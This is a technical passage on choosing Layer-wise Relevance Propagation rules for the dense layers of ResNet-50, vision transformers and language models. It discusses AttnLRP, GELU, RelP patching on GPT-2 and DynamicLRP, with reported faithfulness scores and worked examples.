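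The missing experiment would compare several networks with the same architecture but different degrees of mixing, perhaps produced by changing the width of the dense layers. PURE's clustering could measure the mixing, subject to the caveat about CLIP. The experiment would then change only the rule in the dense layers and score the pixel maps for at least two classes per image. If entanglement should decide the choice of rule, the advantage of LRP-0 over the z+ rule or a large ε ought to grow with the measured mixing. If the advantage stayed the same, there would have to be another reason for preferring LRP-0.

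## Networks with a single linear output layer, and transformers

Most image classifiers designed after VGG-16 have no hidden dense layers in which LRP-0 and LRP-ε could give different maps. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional block produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. Average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over the grid, and one linear layer turns these means into 1,000 logits. Transformers also end in a single linear layer, but they have dense layers in every block below it.

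### One linear layer after pooling

In a single output layer, ε only makes the map for a class fainter, so the remaining choice is between LRP-0 and the rules that favour positive contributions. Write a_pj for the value of channel j at position p, and w_j for the weight from that channel to the chosen class. The values come from a ReLU and are never negative, so LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z+ rule all treat the pooling step identically and share each channel's relevance in proportion to a_pj. With LRP-0 in the output layer, position p then receives

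R_p = (1/49) Σ_j a_pj w_j

Apart from the factor 1/49, this is the map produced by class activation mapping, a separate method for networks of this type.

The z+ rule still loses some class information here. Suppose the grid has two positions, with a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The fur channel has the value 2 at both positions, the whisker channel has the value 1 on the left only, and the muzzle channel has the value 1 on the right only. If their weights into "cat" are 1, 2 and −2, the logit is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. LRP-0 assigns 2 to the left and 0 to the right. The z+ rule drops the muzzle's negative contribution and assigns 1.33 to the left and 0.67 to the right, so a third of the relevance for "cat" falls on the dog. For "dog", the last two weights are swapped, which reverses the split. Applying the z+ rule in one layer therefore makes the two maps more alike but still distinguishable,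 whereas in VGG-16 it would be applied in three successive dense layers.

The choice of rule matters more just below the pooling step. Sixt and colleagues found that on ResNet-50, using LRP-0 in the output layer did not stop the maps from converging when the convolutional layers used LRP-αβ. Many of those convolutional layers also closely resemble dense layers. A 1 × 1 convolution connects every input channel to every output channel at the same position, and the last block of ResNet-50 uses such convolutions to go from 2,048 channels to 512 and back. If entanglement is a reason to use LRP-0 in the dense layers of VGG-16, it should be a reason to use LRP-0 here too. But a composite that assigns rules by layer type would treat these layers as ordinary convolutions.

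### How AttnLRP treats a transformer

A transformer represents each token, which is a piece of text or a patch of an image, by a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens. After each attention step, a dense block processes each token separately. It multiplies by one matrix to obtain a wider layer, applies an activation function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. A normalisation step usually rescales the stream before each attention step and dense block. The vision transformer ViT-B-16 has 12 dense blocks and so 24 of these matrices, but only the last few are near the output, like VGG-16's dense layers.

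Older results for "LRP on transformers" may say little about dense layers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside attention and did not redistribute relevance through the dense blocks. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, gave rules for the whole network:

| Part of the network | Rule in AttnLRP |
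|---|---|
| Linear layers | LRP-ε with a negligible ε; LRP-γ in the dense blocks and convolutions of vision transformers |
| Activation functions | Relevance passes through unchanged |
| Normalisation | Relevance passes through unchanged, as if the scaling factor were constant |
| Softmax in attention | Input times gradient, with a bias term that absorbs some relevance |
| Products of two activations | Half the relevance to each factor |

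Normalisation needs a special rule because gradient × input loses almost all the relevance there. Doubling every input leaves the normalised values almost unchanged, so the products of the inputs and their gradients add up to about zero. With a variance of 1 and the usual stabilising constant of 10⁻⁶, the inputs would keep about a millionth of the relevance. Treating the scaling factor as a constant makes the step linear and conserves the total relevance. An earlier paper proposed this rule as a heuristic, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it from deep Taylor decomposition with a reference point of zero. The derivation adds little support for the rule, because each output then depends on only one input and the Taylor term cancels. Any single-input function gives the same result once the bias's share is also assigned to the input.

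Propagating relevance through the softmax function, which attention uses to turn scores into weights, can cause the same kind of numerical instability as LRP-0. Some earlier methods passed relevance through the softmax unchanged or divided its bias term equally among the inputs. Either way, an input of zero can receive relevance, and the next linear layer then divides by that zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both options on a language model's answer to a question about Mount Everest, the relevances reached about 10¹⁵ in magnitude, whereas with the AttnLRP rule they stayed between −4 and 4.

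The rule for products prevents double counting. If activations of 3 and 2 are multiplied to give 6, gradient × input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. The rule instead assigns half of the 6 to each, so the total stays at 6. Many recent language models need this rule in their dense blocks as well as in attention, because those blocks multiply two activations, one of which gates the other.

Methods still differ in how they treat the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) distinguishes AttnLRP from methods such as conservative propagation, which hold the weights fixed and send relevance only through the values that attention combines.

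### Language models and vision transformers need different rules

Achtibat and colleagues tested these rules with a version of pixel-flipping. They replaced tokens or image patches with zeros, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. A higher score is better, and random orders score about zero.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
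|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Conservative propagation, LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Conservative propagation, LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 (LRP-γ) | 2.50 (LRP-ε) | 10.93 (LRP-ε) |

On the vision transformer, replacing LRP-ε with LRP-γ raised the score by 3.53, while changing the treatment of attention added only 0.13. Because this comparison changed the rule at every depth, it does not directly test the advice from VGG-16 to stay close to the gradient in dense layers, although the result appears to contradict that advice. Using LRP-ε throughout a vision transformer is more like using it in all sixteen layers of VGG-16, where it is widely agreed to give noisy maps, than using it only in the dense layers. A direct test would keep LRP-γ in the lower blocks and change the rule only in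 the last two or three.

As with other ImageNet tests, a rule could do well on this one while losing much of the difference between classes. The skip connections in a transformer might preserve that difference, since relevance can bypass the dense blocks through them, but these scores can't show whether they do.

For language models, Achtibat and colleagues kept LRP-ε because they saw no noise in the maps. They suspect that text is less affected because it consists of discrete tokens, which is plausible but untested. The gains over conservative propagation on LLaMA 2 therefore come from rules other than the one for linear layers. The largest gain was on Mixtral 8x7b, which has gated dense blocks and a softmax that chooses between them. When it answered questions about a passage, the most relevant token lay in the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with conservative propagation.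 On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%.

The same paper uses relevance to find neurons in the dense blocks of the language model Phi-1.5. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", one neuron in layer 17 stood out, and the texts that activated it most were about cold places. Switching it off and strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes words about sweets made the model place ice bears in a candy store. Amplifying the second neuron would probably have had such an effect whatever its relevance, so the experiment shows what the neurons do better than it shows how accurately LRP ranks them. *CRANE* (2026) scores neurons in a similar way, summing each neuron's relevance over the tokens, to find those that matter for a particular language. Both analyses cover dense layers throughout the model, and most of the relevant Phi-1.5 neurons are in its middle layers.

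### What GELU changes

The dense blocks of many transformers use the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

a_k = z_k · Φ(z_k)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Write c_k, as before, for the ratio of a neuron's relevance to its activation. If relevance passes through the activation function unchanged, the neuron has a relevance of a_k c_k to share, and LRP-0 divides it by the pre-activation z_k. The share of a lower neuron j is then

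( a_j w_jk / z_k ) · a_k c_k = a_j · w_jk · ( a_k / z_k ) · c_k

The gradient has the same form but uses the slope of the activation function in place of a_k / z_k. For ReLU the two are equal. For GELU, a_k / z_k is Φ(z_k), while the slope is Φ(z_k) plus z_k times the standard normal density at z_k.

| Pre-activation | GELU activation | Ratio used by LRP-0 | Slope used by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
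| −2 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

LRP-0 is no longer equivalent to gradient × input in networks with GELU, because GELU's slope differs from the ratio of its output to its input. The slope is negative for inputs below about −0.75, so the gradient reverses the sign of contributions passing through the neuron. The ratio equals Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and always lies between 0 and 1. It stays finite near zero because GELU is zero when its input is zero, which is not true of a sigmoid. The ratio has the same properties for SiLU, which replaces Φ with a sigmoid and is common in gated blocks.

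The ratio is the average slope between zero and z_k, so it gives the exact change in the activation when the pre-activation goes to zero. For other changes it is only an estimate, and the slope at z_k can be more accurate. If z_k falls from 2 to 1, GELU falls by 1.11, while the slope predicts a fall of 1.09 and the ratio a fall of 0.98. But the ratio is closer if z_k rises from −1 to 1. GELU then rises by exactly 1, while the ratio predicts a rise of 0.32 and the slope a fall of 0.17.

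GELU also weakens one argument for a sizeable ε. In a ReLU network, LRP-ε replaces an abrupt switch with a gradual gate. With GELU, the factor Φ(z_k) already changes gradually, even under LRP-0. Adding ε multiplies this factor by |z_k| / (|z_k| + ε), which damps neurons close to zero but isn't needed to prevent jumps. LRP-ε still scores low on the vision transformer, which shows that smooth activations do not remove all noise.

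In software, the whole backward pass can be computed as the input times a modified gradient. The program multiplies the pre-activation by Φ(z_k) and treats Φ(z_k) as a constant, and automatic differentiation then computes the modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP-ε this way for forecasting models, with similar local changes for attention and normalisation.

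### RelP and the dense blocks of GPT-2

RelP uses these modified gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation inside a language model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, whose name the model has to supply. A second version of each sentence swaps the two names. To measure a component's true effect, one copies its activation from the second version into the first and records the change in the difference between the two names' logits, which requires a separate run for every component. The usual shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient. RelP replaces that gradient with the ratio of relevance to activation.

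The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the measured effects for the outputs of the dense blocks, over 100 pairs of sentences.

| Model | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |

The gain was smaller in some other models. In Gemma2-2B the correlation rose from 0.910 to 0.952, and in Qwen2-7B from 0.471 to only 0.622. The gradient was often already good for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small it was slightly better than RelP for them.

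All these models used LRP-0 in their linear layers, so the results are good evidence that LRP-0 can work in dense layers at any depth if the rules around it are suitable. The results don't include a comparison with LRP-γ or a large ε, and they don't separate the effect of the activation rule from that of the normalisation rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the gradient's failure to normalisation, and they single out the first dense block of GPT-2 Small as one where the gradient does badly. A few large errors can ruin a correlation, so the very low correlations don't necessarily mean that the gradient was useless for every block.

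The results are least informative about the topmost dense block. A component's RelP score depends only on the layers above it, and only a normalisation step and the linear output layer follow the last dense block's output. The activation rule does not apply to either, and ε can only rescale the relevance from each of the two logits.

Work from 2026 uses RelP with small variations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* copies activations from the normal sentence into the altered one, computes the modified gradient on the altered sentence, and halves it at the products in gated dense blocks.

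### DynamicLRP

LRP software normally needs a rule for each type of layer, so many new architectures require new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead has rules for 47 basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. It follows the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. When a rule needs a value that PyTorch has discarded, the program postpones that step until it can reconstruct the value from operations further down. Across 15 architectures, it had a rule for all but one of 31,465 recorded operations.

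Linear operations use LRP-ε or LRP-γ. The LRP-γ formula enlarges positive weights, as in the version for ReLU networks, but this can fail in a transformer, where activations may be negative. Suppose the inputs are −1 and −2 and the weights are 1 and −1. The contributions are −1 and 2, and the pre-activation is 1. With γ = 1, enlarging the positive weight changes the contributions to −2 and 2, so the denominator is zero. AttnLRP enlarges positive contributions instead, which gives −1 and 4 and a denominator of 3. When the pre-activation is negative, it enlarges the negative contributions, which avoids the sign reversal that affected negative logits.

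Lee and colleagues tested DynamicLRP with flipping tests like those for AttnLRP. The comparison column gives the scores of existing LRP software. For the transformers, these are AttnLRP's scores.

| Model and data | DynamicLRP | Existing LRP software | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.39 |
| ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, film reviews | 3.18 | 3.73 | 1.77 |
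| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia | 2.59 | 3.16 | 1.68 |

VGG-16 is the only model here with a stack of dense layers at the top, but the test compares complete programs, so the small difference can't be attributed to the rule in those layers. On Llama, DynamicLRP used γ = 1, while AttnLRP's default for language models is LRP-ε. Lee and colleagues think their method did worse because it spreads relevance over more tokens. A large γ could have contributed to this, which would support keeping the linear layers of language models close to LRP-0, but the evidence is weak because the two programs also differ in other rules.

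A second test used γ = 0.001, which is practically LRP-0, and measured the share of questions for which the most relevant token lay within the answer the model had picked out of a passage. The share was 88.9% with RoBERTa-large and 98.6% with Flan-T5-large, compared with about 13% for integrated gradients in both models. The dense layers in these models are spread throughout the network, and the result again depends on all the rules together.

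### Mixing in the residual stream

The entanglement argument applies better to the residual stream than to the neurons inside a dense block. GELU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons would generally change what the block computes. The stream has no activation function. In a model with RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, one can merge any normalisation weights into the next matrix, then rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, without changing the model's outputs. With LRP-0 in the linear layers and a constant scaling factor, the ratios of relevance to activation rotate with the stream. Each token's total relevance is therefore unchanged, by the same calculation as for the mixed layers of VGG-16.

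LRP-γ lacks this property, and so does DynamicLRP's rule for addition, which applies wherever a block adds its output to the stream. The rule shares relevance in proportion to absolute values:

R_a = R · |a| / ( |a| + |b| )

Sharing relevance in proportion to absolute values treats every input as support, which was Bach and colleagues' objection to such rules. The result also depends on the axes of the residual stream. Suppose the stream carries (3, 0), a dense block adds (0, 1), and only the first entry of the sum affects the output, with a relevance of 3. The rule correctly assigns the block zero relevance. After a 45-degree rotation, the stream carries (2.12, 2.12), the block adds (−0.71, 0.71), and the two entries of the sum have relevances of 1 and 2. The rule now assigns the block 0.75, although the network computes the same function. Sharing in proportion to signed values assigns the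 block zero in both cases.

The rule for products can break the same kind of consistency without any rotation. If a network multiplies three activations of 2 to get 8, halving the relevance at each product gives 4 to the activation multiplied last and 2 to each of the others. A network that multiplies them in a different order computes the same output but gives the 4 to a different activation. Using LRP-0 in the linear layers therefore can't make the explanation of a whole transformer independent of how the network computes its output.

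The vision transformer is also the clearest case in which another consideration outweighed entanglement. LRP-γ makes the map depend on how the stream encodes its concepts, but it also reduces noise. Using it in place of LRP-ε more than doubled the faithfulness score, so on that test the reduction in noise outweighed any harm from this dependence.
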